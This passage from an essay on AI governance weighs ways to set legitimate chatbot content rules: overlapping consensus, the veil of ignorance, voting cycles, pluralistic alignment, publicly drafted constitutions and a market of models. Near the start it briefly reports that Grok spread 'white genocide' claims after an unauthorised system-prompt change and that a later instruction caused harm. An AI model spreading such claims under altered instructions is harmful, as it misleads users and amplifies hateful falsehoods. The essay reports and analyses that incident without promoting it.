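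xAI had begun publishing Grok's system prompts in May 2025, after blaming Grok's "white genocide" claims on an unauthorised change. Publication helped outsiders find the July instruction. But it didn't prevent the harm, which is a reason to be cautious about treating disclosure as enough.

### Fair procedures in place of neutral answers

If nobody can write neutral rules, perhaps people can still agree on a fair way to write rules. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in "Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment" (2020) that developers should look for principles that people with different beliefs could accept, and that they needn't find the true moral theory. He discussed three ways to find such principles.

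Rawls wanted an overlapping consensus within one democracy, but a global chatbot would need a worldwide one. Gabriel suggested human rights as a starting point. Such a consensus would still forbid help with mass murder and sexual images of children. Its authority would come from people's real agreement, although governments signed the human rights treaties and many citizens never had a say. It offers little help with abortion, because people disagree about it. It might also restrict more than liberals expect, since majorities in every country surveyed opposed letting AI insult religion.

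Another procedure is Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society. *Neutrality* (2014), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, explains that they also don't know their own ideas of a good life, so they can't favour those ideas. Someone who might turn out to be either a dissident or the president would probably protect political criticism and forbid instructions for making nerve gas. In an experiment published in 2023, Laura Weidinger and colleagues had people choose a principle for an AI assistant in a group game. Those who didn't know their own position in the game more often chose the principle of helping the worst-off player.

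On abortion, though, the result depends on whom we put behind the veil. If I might turn out to be the fetus, I will choose differently than if I could only be the woman or her doctor. Patten recounts Thomas Nagel's further objection that the set-up assumes an individualist view of what is worth wanting. And since the agreement is imaginary, whoever works out what people would have agreed to, likely the developer, has the authority in practice.

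Gabriel's other option is social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Suppose three equally large groups rank three policies for questions about abortion:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Balanced summary | Refusal | Model's own opinion |
| Group B | Refusal | Model's own opinion | Balanced summary |
| Group C | Model's own opinion | Balanced summary | Refusal |

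Majority voting may not settle how an AI should respond. If two-thirds of voters prefer a balanced summary to a refusal, two-thirds prefer a refusal to an opinion, and two-thirds prefer an opinion to a balanced summary, then each policy loses to one of the others, and whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the winner. Voting could also restrict anything a majority dislikes, including a minority's religion, unless some rights are exempt from the vote. The authority of a vote comes from the voters and from whoever decides who votes and on what.

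### Pluralistic alignment

A developer could try to serve many sets of values instead of one, an approach known as pluralistic alignment. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024), Taylor Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three forms.

An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers, which is nearly the same as reasonable pluralism in the paper by Fisher and colleagues. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. Such a model would describe several positions on abortion but leave out, say, the view that women should be executed for having one. Whoever decides which answers are reasonable has the authority, so the regress returns.

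A steerable model answers from whatever perspective the user chooses. A Catholic student could ask for an answer based on Catholic teaching, and her secular classmate could ask for a feminist one. The user has most of the authority, but the developer still decides which perspectives are available, and almost nobody would want a model that users could steer into helping a terrorist.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives answers in the same proportions as some population. If 60% of a country supports legal abortion, about 600 of 1,000 separate answers would support it. This is useful for simulating a survey, and Sorensen and colleagues found evidence that standard post-training can make models worse at it. An individual who wants advice, however, gets something closer to a random draw from that population's views. No opinion is forbidden outright, but opinions that are rare in the population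 the developer chose to copy are also rare in the model's answers.

These forms can be combined. A chatbot could summarise the main views on abortion by default and argue for one on request, which is roughly the aim of OpenAI's and Anthropic's current policies.

### Principles drafted by the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to help write principles for a chatbot. Participants voted on statements about how it should behave and could add their own. The organisers then turned the statements with broad support into a constitution and trained a small model on it.

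About half of the public's principles overlapped with those Anthropic was already using, but the public put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's, and it did about as well on language and mathematics. This is encouraging because it suggests that a company can give outsiders some power without making its product worse.

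The organisers left out statements that divided the participants, including some about whether individual liberty or the common good should come first. Such a public constitution can therefore support widely accepted restrictions, such as one against helping people hurt others, but it gives little guidance on divisive questions such as abortion. Its authority is also limited, because a thousand Americans don't represent users in Indonesia and Anthropic's staff still had to select the statements, combine them and write the training instructions.

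### Choosing among models

When users can choose among models, each person decides which restrictions to accept. One user could pick a chatbot that declines to discuss abortion, and her neighbour could pick one that debates it. Fisher and colleagues compare a market of differing models to a free press, in which each newspaper has a bias but readers can consult several.

For a range of models to approximate neutrality together, the models have to differ, and people have to know how they differ. Fisher and colleagues cite research that found a liberal bias in most current models. They propose a "political nutrition label" that would report a model's leanings on economic and social questions, with separate labels for different countries. They don't say who should write the label, but whoever does would need a standard of neutrality to measure the leanings against. Many people would also use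 the label to find a model that agrees with them.

Letting users choose among models with different rules does not protect other people, however. A man who wants fake nudes of a colleague would look for a model that allows them, and she would have no say in his choice. Some restrictions therefore have to apply to every model, and only a law or an agreement among all developers could impose them.
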